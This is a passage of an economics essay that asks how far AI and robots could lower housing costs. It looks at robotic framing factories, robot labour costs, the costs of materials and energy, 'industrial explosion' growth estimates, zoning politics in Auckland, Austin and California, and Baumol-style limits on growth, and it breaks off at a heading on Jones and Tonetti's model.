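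Roughly one in eight new homes in Japan is prefabricated. Companies such as Sekisui House market these homes for their quality and earthquake resistance, often at a higher price than a conventional house. Japanese owners also tend to replace houses after a few decades, which gives the factories steadier work. Both countries show that prefabrication can last as a business, but not that it greatly lowers costs.

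Promise Robotics, the Toronto start-up that will supply D.R. Horton, is trying to avoid the old problems by keeping its factories small. *Promise Robotics strikes deal to supply largest US homebuilder DR Horton* (Scott, 2026) reports that the company's Phoenix plant will cover 16,000 square feet, about the floor area of eight ordinary houses. The company fits standard industrial robots with its own tools. Its software turns a builder's existing design into instructions for the robots, which make walls, floors, stairs and roofs. This could let one factory make many different houses without anyone reprogramming the robots by hand.

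Horton gets the output without buying a factory, so Promise carries the risk of a slump instead. Promise says it has completed more than 200 builds and has contracts for just over 2,500 homes. The Phoenix plant should start work in early 2027, so it has no measured costs yet. Kaufman calculates that the deal covers about 1.5% of one year of Horton's output, and thinks the clearest sign of success would be Horton ordering more.

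Even a successful frame factory would lower the price of a home only slightly. Site labour for framing costs about $27,000 on a $500,000 home, based on the shares in the table of trades. Halving that would save about $13,000, or less than 3% of the price.

### A robot as good as a tradesperson

Suppose, however, that a company builds a general-purpose robot that can do anything a skilled tradesperson can, just as quickly and carefully. It could lay tiles in the morning and fit a sink in the afternoon, so even short jobs would justify the time spent setting it up. It would also weaken the case for building houses in factories, because moving the robot to the site would cost less than moving a house there.

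The cost of the robot per hour is

r = purchase price / working hours over its life + upkeep and power + supervisor's pay / number of robots supervised

The purchase price of a $100,000 robot that works for 10,000 hours comes to $10 an hour. Upkeep and power add $5 an hour, and one supervisor paid $60 an hour for every four robots adds $15, which brings the total to $30 an hour. A $50,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours, with $4.50 an hour for upkeep and one supervisor for every 20 robots, costs $10 an hour. A $20,000 robot, close to prices that Musk has suggested for Tesla's humanoid, would cost $3 an hour if it also lasted 20,000 hours, upkeep came to $1.40 an hour and one supervisor oversaw 100 robots.

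Wages are only part of what a customer pays for labour, so comparing these figures with a builder's wage alone would be misleading. Site labour on the $500,000 home costs about $161,000 and takes about 1,700 hours, or $95 an hour. If a worker costs $45 an hour in pay and benefits, the other $50 covers vans, tools, insurance, managers, idle time and the subcontractor's profit. Some of it may also be permit fees, which the rough split between labour and materials leaves out.

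The table shows two possibilities. In the first, robots replace the workers' pay, and the subcontractors' other costs stay the same. In the second, those other costs fall in proportion to the cost of the work. Land and material prices don't change in either.

| Robot cost per hour | Home price if only pay falls | Home price if subcontractors' other costs fall too |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $474,500 (−5%) | $446,300 (−11%) |
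| $10 | $440,500 (−12%) | $374,800 (−25%) |
| $3 | $428,600 (−14%) | $349,700 (−30%) |

How subcontractors reorganise therefore matters more than whether the robot costs $10 or $3. If a plumbing firm sends a robot in the same van and still pays for the same office and insurance, customers save much less than if a builder keeps a few robots on site that do every trade. The larger saving seems more likely in the long run, because a robot that can do every trade removes much of the need for separate firms, each with its own managers and profit.

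Construction costs would fall by a larger percentage than the home's price. In the $10 case with lower subcontractor costs, construction would cost 39% less, falling from $322,000 to about $197,000. In a city that limits the number of homes, landowners could take most of that saving.

At $3 an hour, the robots would cost about $5,100 a house. Subcontractors' other costs would add about $5,600 if they fell in proportion. The buyer would still pay about $178,000 for the finished lot, overhead, selling costs, finance and the builder's profit. Some of these costs would probably fall too, because robots could work at night and finish the house sooner, so the builder would borrow for less time. The largest single cost would be materials and components, at $161,000, or 46% of the new price.

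## Do materials, energy and time set a floor under costs?

Materials and components make up about $161,000 of the price of a $500,000 home. Most of that money pays for the labour, machines and transport needed to turn rock, ore and trees into cables, windows and cabinets. AI could lower many of these costs, so the physical minimum cost of materials is far below what builders pay today. Land close to other people is different because machines can't make more of it.

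### What a house is made of

*Life-Cycle Energy, Costs, and Strategies for Improving a Single-Family House* (Keoleian, Blanchard and Reppe, 2001) estimated that a 2,450-square-foot house in Ann Arbor, Michigan, together with its garage and unfinished basement, took 293 tonnes of materials to build. The table covers five bulk materials that make up about nine tenths of this weight. It gives energy in gigajoules (GJ), each about 278 kilowatt-hours.

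| Material | Weight | Energy to produce it | Cost as a raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 181 tonnes | 290 GJ | $5,600 |
| Gravel | 63 tonnes | 57 GJ | $900 |
| Lumber | 15 tonnes | 164 GJ | $9,200 |
| Steel | 3.9 tonnes | 145 GJ | $3,900 |
| Copper | 0.26 tonnes | 13 GJ | $2,700 |
| Total | 263 tonnes | about 670 GJ | $22,300 |

The prices of copper ($4.80 a pound), cement ($160 a tonne) and gravel ($14.50 a tonne) are 2025 estimates from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). The cost of concrete covers only its ingredients and assumes a mix of 12% cement and 80% sand and stone. Steel at $1,000 a tonne and lumber at $600 are rough assumptions. The weights include replacement parts over 50 years, which slightly overstates the amounts of steel and copper.

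The amount of concrete in a house varies widely. *Maintenance and Expansion*, a study of European buildings, gives an average of 119 tonnes for a single-family house in northern Europe, with a range from zero to 216. The US Energy Department's *Buildings Energy Data Book* (2012) lists only 19 tons for a typical American house, so the Michigan basement probably explains much of the difference. But concrete's ingredients are cheap, so leaving out the basement would save only a few thousand dollars in raw materials.

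Apartments also use a lot of material. According to *Material stocks and embodied carbon in UK buildings*, the structure of a concrete-framed building weighs an average of 1,276 kilograms per square metre, compared with 895 for a steel-framed one. At those averages, a 1,000-square-foot apartment would account for about 119 tonnes of structure in a concrete-framed building and 83 tonnes in a steel-framed one. The Copper Development Association's *Copper in the Home* puts the copper in an apartment of that size at 278 pounds, compared with 439 pounds in a 2,100-square-foot house.

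### From raw materials to components

The five materials in the table cost about 14% of the $161,000 that a builder pays for materials and components. The table leaves out drywall, glass, plastics, paint and other lighter materials. Doubling the total to allow for these gives about $45,000, or 28%. The comparison is rough because the two houses differ and the $161,000 depends on Potter's rule of thumb.

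The other $116,000 or so pays for making and delivering the components. A window starts as sand and plastic or aluminium. A glassworks melts the sand, another factory cuts and seals the panes, and a distributor stores the window and sends it to the site. Each firm pays its workers, maintains its machines and takes a profit. If AI and robots halved these costs, a $500,000 home would cost about $58,000 less to build, more than twice what free design would save.

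Halving them may be difficult, since many of these factories already use little labour. But the $45,000 isn't a true minimum, because it includes the wages of miners, loggers and lorry drivers.

Better design can also reduce the use of one material, though often by using more of another. Keoleian and colleagues redesigned the Michigan house with wooden basement walls, among other changes. The new design needed 103 tonnes of concrete instead of 181, but 156 tonnes of gravel instead of 63, mainly for drainage. The house used 60% less energy over its lifetime, including construction, but cost $22,800 more to buy, which roughly cancelled the saving on energy bills.

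### The minimum set by energy and chemistry

Producing the materials and building the original house took 942 GJ, excluding the energy stored in the wood. At an illustrative $10 per GJ, that energy would cost about $9,400, less than 2% of the price of a $500,000 home. Free energy would therefore save at most about $9,400, mostly through lower material prices.

Some of this energy use is unavoidable. Cement makers heat limestone to about 1,450°C, which drives carbon dioxide out of the rock whatever fuel they burn. Steelmakers who start from iron ore have to remove its oxygen. A better kiln wastes less heat, and a mill that melts scrap avoids most of the oxygen removal, but both still need energy. Copper has to come from ore or scrap, and as miners use up the richest ore they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne.

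### Waiting for mines, factories and concrete

Other limits concern how quickly producers can expand. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long new factories take to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a range for power plants, excluding permitting. The last three rows of the table are engineering and mining rules of thumb.

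| Step | Typical time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6–12 months | Robot crews working day and night |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Faster permits, larger crews |
| Converting an American car plant | 6–10 months | Machines already in stock |
| New power plant | 1–3 years | Standard designs, faster equipment deliveries |
| New copper mine, from discovery | Often more than 10 years | Faster exploration, permits and construction |
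| Concrete reaching its specified strength | 28 days, in the usual test | Faster-hardening mixes |
| Soft clay settling under a heavy load | Months to years | Drains, temporary extra weight, deep piles |

More workers can shorten most of these delays, but they can't make concrete harden or clay settle faster. Testing also takes time. A new railway needs months of trial running because some faults appear only when trains use the line.

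Waiting for physical processes such as concrete hardening usually adds little to the price of a house. A builder with $200,000 tied up in an unfinished home at 8% interest pays about $1,300 in interest for each month of delay. Most builders also start on the walls well before the foundation reaches full strength. Delays matter much more on a tunnel or power station, where a company may have billions of dollars tied up for years.

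### When demand outruns supply

Slow expansion matters most when demand jumps. As with housing, the percentage rise in price is about the percentage rise in demand divided by the sum of the supply elasticity, E, and the demand elasticity, D. Suppose demand for copper rises by 6% and D is 0.2. If mines can barely increase output at first, so E is 0.1, the price rises by 20%. Once new mines have opened and E reaches 1, the price is only 5% above its old level.

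Copper has recently become much more expensive. USGS projected a record average of $4.80 a pound for 2025, up 14% in a year, as shutdowns and poorer ore limited output at American mines. *Copper Hit $6.65 a Pound* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the price reached that level on 2 June 2026 and links the rise to tariffs. The increase of $1.85 a pound adds only about $800 to the cost of a house with 439 pounds of copper.

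Prices can also rise without a jump in demand. According to the USGS, the price of American cement rose from $127 a tonne in 2021 to $160 in 2025, although consumption fell slightly. The price of sand and gravel rose by 38% over the same period, while consumption fell by 8%. General inflation accounts for a good part of both increases.

An AI boom could make housing more expensive for several years before making it cheaper, because it could raise the price of many inputs at once. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that investors would rush to build robots and automated factories, outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder argues that physical goods would therefore become more expensive at first. If the prices of all materials and components rose by 20%, the $500,000 home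 would cost about $32,000 more.

### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually become fast enough to overcome such shortages. Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them, and it can't manufacture workers. If AI could guide robots through almost all skilled work, machines could dig the ore, make the parts, assemble more robots and build more factories and power plants. This "industrial explosion" of machines building more machines would continue until natural resources became scarce.

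They expect output to double "every few years or even months", and give two calculations to support this. The slower one starts from the time it takes to build a factory. If a set of automated factories can copy itself in T years, and a share s of the factories works on making copies, the doubling time is

T × ln 2 / ln(1 + s)

With T at two years and s at 75%, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

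The faster calculation starts from what a robot could earn. A $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could work about five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year. At the same hourly wage, it would earn about $250,000 a year, less $25,000 in running costs, and pay for itself in under six months. If its owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number could double in about that time. But this works only while robots are scarce. As more of them compete for the same work, each will earn less, and they will also need buildings, steel and electricity to do it.

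Binder's method takes account of these other inputs. It uses the American government's tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with the machines and buildings that each one needs. In an economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

g = (1 − a) / k − δ

Here a is the share of output that production uses up as materials and fuel, k is the value of machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and δ is the share of those machines and buildings that wears out each year. If a is 0.4, k is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, then g is 0.7 a year and output doubles in about 12 months. If k were 1.5 instead, doubling would take more than two years.

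Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, estimates a doubling time of four to eight months when production methods can also change.

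These are speeds for an economy that already has the right mix of factories and robots. Building up that mix would take several years. Binder expects electricity generation, which needs a lot of equipment, to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

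Robot production would also start from a low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The current world supply of precision gears for their joints is enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, but more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Their estimates don't count robots helping to build more robots, which might speed up growth later.

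The calculations show what machines could do if they could replace almost every worker. They don't show that such machines are close. Neither of MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculations includes permitting delays. The calculations also measure all physical output, not housing alone. Binder's fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals and energy, so people would have to divert some of its output to get more housing. Bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 20 months, it would grow tenfold in about five and a half years.

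### How far away are the resource limits?

Limited resources will eventually stop explosive growth, but there is room for a great deal of it first. People have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if built-up land had to grow in step with output, output could increase more than 60-fold before using all of it. At 30% growth a year, reaching that limit would take about 16 years.

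Energy is even less of a constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply 100 times as much energy as people use today. They count all of this sunlight, but ordinary solar panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity, so the panels would probably need several times that area.

The same plan would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the 6.6 billion that geologists have found or expect to find. Ordinary rock contains far more, but at concentrations too low to be worth mining today. Engineers would have to extract this copper much more cheaply or use less in each panel.

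Poorer ores would probably slow growth only a little. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy. But mining is only about 1% of output, so this would reduce Binder's maximum growth rate from about 0.79 a year to 0.77. Oil would run short much sooner, since building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

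### Land and the cost of height

Land is the one input that factories can't produce. There is plenty of it in total, with urban areas covering only 3% of the United States in 2020, according to the Center for Sustainable Systems' *Residential Buildings Factsheet*. But most of the rest is far from jobs, schools and other people, and some of it has little water. Pipes and desalination can bring water to a dry plot at a price, but they can't change how far it is from a city.

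Land close to a city centre is limited. A circle with a ten-mile radius contains about 201,000 acres. If half of this is used for housing, at four homes an acre, it has room for about 400,000 homes. Doubling the radius quadruples the land, but all the added land is further from the centre. Baum-Snow and Duranton identify the growing scarcity of large undeveloped sites in desirable places as one reason American housing supply has become less responsive.

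Builders can put more homes on the same land by building upwards, but each extra floor tends to cost more than the one below. The lower columns must carry more weight, the frame must resist stronger winds, and the building needs more powerful pumps and longer lift shafts. On every floor, lifts and stairs also take up space the owner could otherwise sell.

Suppose that land costs L per square foot, the ground floor costs c per square foot to build, and each further floor costs h more than the one below. If the building covers the whole plot, the average cost per square foot with n floors is

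L / n + c + h × (n − 1) / 2

Adding floors to a building spreads the cost of the land over more space but raises the average cost of construction. The total cost per unit of floor space is lowest at about √(2L / h) floors, where L is the cost of land and h is how much more each floor costs to build than the one below it. The table uses illustrative figures of $1,000 for L, $5 for h and $300 for c, the base cost of construction.

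| Floors | Land per sq ft of floor | Construction per sq ft | Total | Total if construction costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 | $1,150 |
| 5 | $200 | $310 | $510 | $355 |
| 10 | $100 | $323 | $423 | $261 |
| 20 | $50 | $348 | $398 | $224 |
| 40 | $25 | $398 | $423 | $224 |

At first the cheapest building has 20 floors. If AI halved the cost of construction, including the extra cost of building higher, the cheapest would have about 28 floors. Cheaper construction can therefore partly make up for scarce land.

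Height limits reduce the saving. In the example, halving construction costs saves 44% on a 20-floor building, 30% under a five-floor limit and 12% under a one-floor limit. These figures assume that land prices don't change.

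## Would the rules give way if AI made building cheap?

Height limits and other land-use rules can cancel much of the saving from cheaper building, so it matters how long they would last. Recent reforms suggest that some would go, but slowly. In Auckland, the best-studied success, 12 years passed between the first political step and a record number of building permits.

### Why homeowners defend the limits

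*The Rise of the Homevoters* (Fischel, 2016) explains local planning by what homeowners have at stake. A family with most of its savings in one house can't spread its risk the way an investor in many companies can. It can insure the house against fire but not against losing value if a block of flats is built next door, so its safest course is to vote against the flats.

Fischel argues that these "homevoters" took control of American planning in the 1970s. Inflation and tax advantages turned houses into investments, and housing rose from about 21% of household wealth in 1970 to 30% in 1979. New environmental laws gave homeowners ways to challenge projects that local councils had approved, and let them oppose building without mentioning house prices.

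Glaeser and Gyourko reach a similar view by drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that organised groups gradually accumulate rules that favour their own members. Glaeser and Gyourko think American homeowners have become such a group, using regulation to keep outsiders out.

Neighbours are easier to organise than the people who would benefit from new homes. Suppose that a new building lowers the value of 50 houses by $20,000 each and the rent of 100,000 tenants by $2 a month each. The tenants save $2.4 million a year between them, but each saves only $24, so none has much reason to attend a hearing. Many of the people who would live in the building don't yet live in the area, so they can't vote there. Gyourko adds that local regulators don't have to consider outsiders, which biases them towards refusal.

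Cheaper construction could make homeowners more determined to stop others from building. In the city where a home sells for $1 million and costs $500,000 to build, suppose the council lifted every limit and competition pushed the price down to the building cost plus $100,000 for land and profit. Each owner would lose $400,000, or $650,000 if AI had already halved the building cost. But if the limits stayed in place for everyone else, an owner allowed to add a second house would gain about $500,000 today and $750,000 after the fall in costs. Each owner would therefore have more reason to seek permission for their own plot and to oppose it for everyone else's.

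The best test of Fischel's theory comes from New York, where most people rent. *Urban Land-Use Regulation* examines more than 200,000 lots that the city considered rezoning between 2002 and 2009. City Observatory reports that lots in areas with high home ownership were 43% more likely to get tighter limits and 25% less likely to get looser ones. Planners may have had other reasons to protect these areas, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers control big-city zoning.

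### What could weaken them

Higher profits from building would give landowners more to spend on changing the rules. In the same city, permission for 1,000 homes is worth about $500 million to the owner of an empty site. If AI halved building costs, that permission would be worth $750 million. The owner could spend some of that on lobbying, and some on parks or cash payments to the neighbours.

Cheap building has changed local rules before. In the 1940s, Levitt wanted to build houses on concrete slabs, but the town of Hempstead required basements. According to Fischel, the company packed a hearing with war veterans who needed homes, a local newspaper campaigned for the project, and the town gave Levitt almost everything it asked for. However, homeowners were less organised then than they are now.

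Competition between places also helps, but it may not last. A town that welcomes builders can attract workers and employers from a town that doesn't, as Sun Belt towns did for decades. Once the newcomers own homes, though, they have a reason to oppose more building. "I sell to people who become my enemies," one developer near Boston complained. In Miami, the number of new homes in expensive, low-density areas has fallen by 92% since the 1970s, according to AEI's *More Evidence of How Housing Regulation Is Bad for Housing* (2025).

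A state or national government can overrule a town, and its voters include many of the people the town's rules keep out. Congress has just limited lawsuits over federal environmental reviews. But a larger government isn't always more permissive. Fischel's *Political Structure and Exclusionary Zoning* cites Montgomery County, Maryland, which had over 870,000 people in 2000 and required 25 acres per home in large parts of the county. Towns can also resist state laws. A 2021 Massachusetts law withholds state money from towns that don't allow apartments near railway stations, but Baum-Snow notes that Milton and Needham still voted down plans to allow them.

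### Four reforms

The table compares what followed four attempts to loosen the rules.

| Reform | New homes | Rents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland allows denser housing on three quarters of residential land, 2016 | About 52,200 extra permits | About 22% lower than without the reform | Seven years for permits, six for rents |
| Austin loosens many rules, mostly from 2015 | 120,000 in total; the reforms' share is unknown | Down 16% from December 2021 to January 2026 | About seven years before rents began to fall |
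| California exempts many urban homes from environmental review, 2025 | No count yet | No estimate yet | Too early to judge |
| Chicago allows denser housing near stations, 2013 and 2015 | No measurable increase | No estimate, but property prices rose | Five years |

### Auckland and the argument about it

New Zealand's parliament began the process in 2010 by merging Auckland's seven city and district councils into one and requiring it to write a single plan. Greenaway-McGrevy's *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland* calls the merger an important precursor to the reform. This fits Fischel's *The Homevoter Hypothesis*, which argues that American homeowners resist merging city governments because they expect business groups to dominate the merged government.

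Permits in Auckland rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022. *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) estimates how many permits the reform caused by comparing the city with a "synthetic" Auckland, a weighted mix of other New Zealand areas chosen to resemble it before the reform. By 2021 the real Auckland was issuing 12.2 permits per thousand residents and the synthetic one 5.9. Over seven years the difference was 52,200 permits, or 46% of the total. When Greenaway-McGrevy repeated the calculation for 50 other areas, as if each had passed the reform, none stood out as much as Auckland.

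The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute that the reform had any such effect. In *The Auckland myth*, published by Fresh Economic Thinking, they criticise an earlier study that compared parts of Auckland with each other and found 21,808 extra permits. That study assumed that building would have followed a straight-line trend without the reform. When Murray and Helm fitted a curve instead, the effect fell to about 4,500 permits. They also object that the study left out permits from an earlier programme of special housing areas, and that Wellington had a similar boom without the reform.

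Donovan and Maltman reply in *Dispelling myths* (2024) that the earlier result holds with the missing permits included, and that many of those permits were for land the reform didn't affect. They leave Wellington out of their comparison because it was changing its zoning too. Murray and Helm had said that a proper verdict would require comparing the whole of Auckland with similar cities. The 2025 study comes close to this and doesn't depend on a straight line, although Helm has called an earlier version of its results "utterly implausible".

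One of Murray and Helm's criticisms does reduce the gain. Builders often demolish an old house to make room for new ones, and some never use their permits. Murray and Helm calculate that the housing stock has grown by only 69 homes for every 100 permits since 2020. At that rate, 52,200 permits would add about 36,000 homes, or 7% of the number Auckland had in 2016.

Using the same method, Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2024) estimate in *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?* that rents six years after the reform would have been 28% higher without it. That effect looks larger than one would expect from 7% more homes. Housing costs still rose, but Greenaway-McGrevy concludes that the reform slowed the increase considerably. The 2023 census also showed supply outpacing demand for the first time in a generation, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Will upzoning deliver housing affordability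 for everyone?* The reform probably added many homes, but the size of its effect on rents is less certain.

### Austin's boom and what ended it

Austin changed its rules in stages, making small backyard homes easier to build in 2015, ending almost all parking requirements in 2023 and cutting the minimum plot for a house from 5,750 to 1,800 square feet in 2024. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Austin's Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026) reports that the city's housing stock grew by 30% between 2015 and 2024, compared with 9% nationally. The city also more than halved its review times for site plans between 2023 and 2024, before it tried an AI tool for checking plans in 2025.

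Rents fell most in cheaper homes. In large apartment buildings across the metropolitan area, rents fell by 11.4% in older, more basic buildings between 2023 and 2024, and by 2.6% in the newest. When richer tenants move into new apartments, landlords of older ones have to compete for the remaining tenants.

The reforms don't fully explain the fall in rents, because rents had risen by 93% in the 2010s, which gave builders a strong reason to build. KEDT's *Austin rents dropped over 7% since last year* (2026) also attributes the fall partly to fewer people moving to the city. But high rents don't produce a building boom where the rules prevent one. San Francisco builds little, and when the AI industry brought new demand there, rents rose by 14.3% in a year, according to Kaufman's *The Apartment Supply Wave Is Ending* (2026).

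Austin's builders have since slowed down. *Apartment Openings Are Falling Fastest in the South* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that 60% fewer apartments will open there in 2026 than in 2025. Austin still ranks second in the country for new apartments, according to *Austin leads as No. 2 city for most new apartments built* (CultureMap Austin, 2026). *Austin’s Emerging Momentum is Driven by What Isn’t Being Built* (Sen, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the fall in prices, which made new projects less profitable.

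AI could keep such a boom going for longer. Permissive rules let builders respond to high rents, and cheaper construction would lower the rent at which they stop. If an apartment costs $300,000 to build, including land, and investors want 6% a year, they need $1,500 a month in rent after running costs, and they stop building once rents fall below that. If the apartment cost $200,000, they would continue until rents fell to $1,000.

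### California's partial retreat

CEB's *From Environmental Review to Threshold Fights* (2026) describes how California's environmental law let neighbours, and even business rivals, delay projects for reasons that had little to do with the environment. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 130 and SB 131, to limit this. According to SV@Home (2025), he passed them through the state budget to avoid the usual process, which had weakened similar reforms.

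AB 130 exempts housing in built-up areas from review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) if it meets certain conditions. The city must then decide on the project within 104 or 164 days of receiving a complete application, depending on consultation with Native American tribes (Nossaman, *CEQA Reform is Here*). Developers were using the exemption by June 2026, but Nixon Peabody expects opponents to start disputing whether projects qualify (*California's AB 130 shapes CEQA exemptions, faster pathways to infill housing*, 2026). Loeb & Loeb wrote in January 2026 that it was not yet clear how many homes the new laws would produce (*2025 California Housing Legislative Update*).

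The politics have already become harder. In August 2026 legislators voted to narrow another of the 2025 exemptions, for advanced manufacturing (CalMatters' *A year after their promise, lawmakers again reform environmental planning* (2026)). In November voters rejected Proposition 45, which would have set deadlines for environmental reviews and lawsuits, even though business groups backed it and had money for a campaign (LAist's *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (2026)). Even pro-housing groups disagreed about it, because some feared that it would encourage sprawl (Christopher's *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?* (2026)).

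### Permission that nobody uses

In Chicago, the planning researcher Yonah Freemark found that allowing denser building near stations raised property prices but did not increase building permits within five years. Gyourko cites more recent research on Chicago and New York suggesting that loosening density limits there adds at most 10% to 15% more space over several decades.

One reason is that a developer usually has to buy and demolish a building that people already use. Replacing it pays only if

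n × (p − c) > v

Here n is the number of new homes, p is the price of each, c is the cost of building each one, including profit, and v is the value of the existing property. Suppose a city allows three homes where there is now a $500,000 house. If each new home sells for $450,000 and costs $350,000 to build, the developer can pay only $300,000 for the site, so the old house stays. If AI cuts the building cost per home to $250,000, the developer can pay $600,000, and the project goes ahead.

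Small backyard homes have a similar problem. Vancouver legalised them along its back lanes in 2009, but Baum-Snow cites research showing that they cost about as much to build there as they will ever earn in rent. A moderate fall in building costs would make many of them profitable.

In cities that already allow more building than anyone finds worthwhile, cheaper construction could produce many more homes without further reform. But residents who tolerate a permissive zoning law while nobody uses it may try to repeal it once demolition begins.

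### Building somewhere else

Builders could avoid the strictest rules by building where there are few rules. The American government owns huge areas of empty land, but Gyourko points out that most of it is far from any jobs. The desert at the edge of Las Vegas is one exception.

Cheap housing may not make up for a worse location. Suppose a household earns $100,000 in an expensive city and pays $36,000 in rent. In a new town it would earn $70,000 and pay $15,000, which leaves it $9,000 worse off before tax. Rent in the new town would have to fall to $6,000 to close the gap.

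Special zones, where a government suspends its usual rules, have the same problem unless they are in the right place. Shenzhen in China grew from a few hundred thousand people when it became a special economic zone in 1980 to more than 17 million by 2020, but it also lies next to Hong Kong. Zones also depend on political support. In 2022 the Honduran congress voted to repeal the law behind the country's self-governing zones, after investors had begun building in one of them.

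Some countries have more permissive rules nationwide. Japan has 12 types of zone, and most of them allow several kinds of building by right. But few people can move to another country for a cheaper home, so Japan is useful mainly as a model for other governments.

### What the rules protect

Some limits on building do more good than harm. Baum-Snow points out that many people dislike density, and that large minimum plot sizes protect a town's budget by keeping out households that would pay less in tax than they use in services. Fischel goes further and argues that homeowners often govern well, because a bad school or a polluted stream lowers the value of their own homes. According to Fennell's *Homes Rule* (2002), Fischel claims that homeowners' decisions are more efficient than a state or national government's would be. His argument is more convincing for schools and streams than for housing,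 where much of the harm from limits falls on people who live elsewhere.

AI could probably help most with safety rules. In 2025 Austin began to allow a single staircase in apartment buildings of up to five storeys with no more than 20 homes. Software could simulate fires and evacuations in thousands of designs, which would help a city decide when one staircase is safe enough. The city would still need data from real fires to check the simulations.

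Environmental protection may not need a long review of every project. AB 130 replaces some of that review with written conditions. For example, developers have to check the site for contamination and can't put balconies within 500 feet of a freeway, according to *New Laws 2026*. Software can check a drawing against such conditions, and cheap sensors could show whether the finished building meets them. Rare habitats are harder to protect this way, because a general rule may miss what is unusual about a site.

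Robots could shorten the months of noise and dust for neighbours, provided the robots don't work through the night. AI could also show how much sun a garden would lose to a tall building next door, but it couldn't prevent the shadow. On heritage, machines could carve stone and restore old fronts more cheaply, which would help if people care about the look of a street, but even a perfect copy wouldn't satisfy those who care that the building is old.

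Governments could also deal with the fear Fischel describes by insuring homeowners against a fall in value. Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, began offering a version of this in the late 1970s. The insurer has to separate the effect of new construction on a home's value from that of the wider market, and AI could make those estimates cheaper and more accurate. But insurance suits losses that affect a few homes at a time. If a reform lowered prices across a whole city, as its supporters hope, almost every owner would claim at once.

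## Can slow building hold back growth in the whole economy?

If planning rules loosen as slowly as they did in Auckland, homes, factories and power lines could stay scarce for decades while AI makes most other things cheap. A slow industry can reduce growth across the whole economy, because people spend a rising share of their money on whatever stays scarce. How far growth falls depends mostly on how easily people can do without the scarce goods.

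### How a small slow sector becomes a large one

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest way of shifting tasks from people to machines, in both research and production. If machines took over every task in both, growth could explode. But Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci explain in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) that hard-to-improve sectors limit growth even if AI can replace people in producing ideas.

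A two-sector example like Baumol's shows how this works. Suppose that a stagnant sector, where productivity never rises, takes 20% of all spending. In the rest of the economy productivity grows by 30% a year, so the stagnant sector's relative price rises by 30% a year too. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of output is 0.5, so people spend more on the stagnant product as its price rises. If s₀ is its starting share of spending and g is productivity growth elsewhere, its share s after t years is given by

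s / (1 − s) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) × (1 + g)^((1 − σ) × t)

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces. Statisticians calculate its real growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of current spending. If one sector with a share s of spending doesn't grow, and the rest of the economy grows at rate g, real GDP grows at about (1 − s) × g.

| Year | Stagnant share of spending | GDP growth | Size of the economy (start = 1) |
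|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 16% | 5.8 |
| 20 | 78% | 7% | 15 |

Growth falls by more than two thirds, but only after the economy has grown to 15 times its original size. At 2% a year, that would take about 137 years. The next table shows how the result changes with σ and the size of the stagnant sector.

| Starting share | σ | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
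|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 28.5% | 25% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 24% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 24% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| 20% | 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 18% | 9% | 3% |

Construction is only about 4% to 5% of American GDP, so the top row fits it best. Housing is more than a tenth of GDP, counting rent and the value homeowners get from living in their own homes.

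These figures assume that workers can move into the stagnant sector and produce more there. A law that fixes the number of homes prevents this. If the stagnant sector starts with 20% of spending, σ is 0.5 and the sector's output can't grow at all, its share of spending rises to 78% after 10 years and 98% after 20. Economic growth falls to 7% after 10 years and 0.6% after 20, and the economy can never become more than five times its original size. Legal limits on quantity can hold back growth much more than slow productivity growth does.

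### Jones and Tonetti's model

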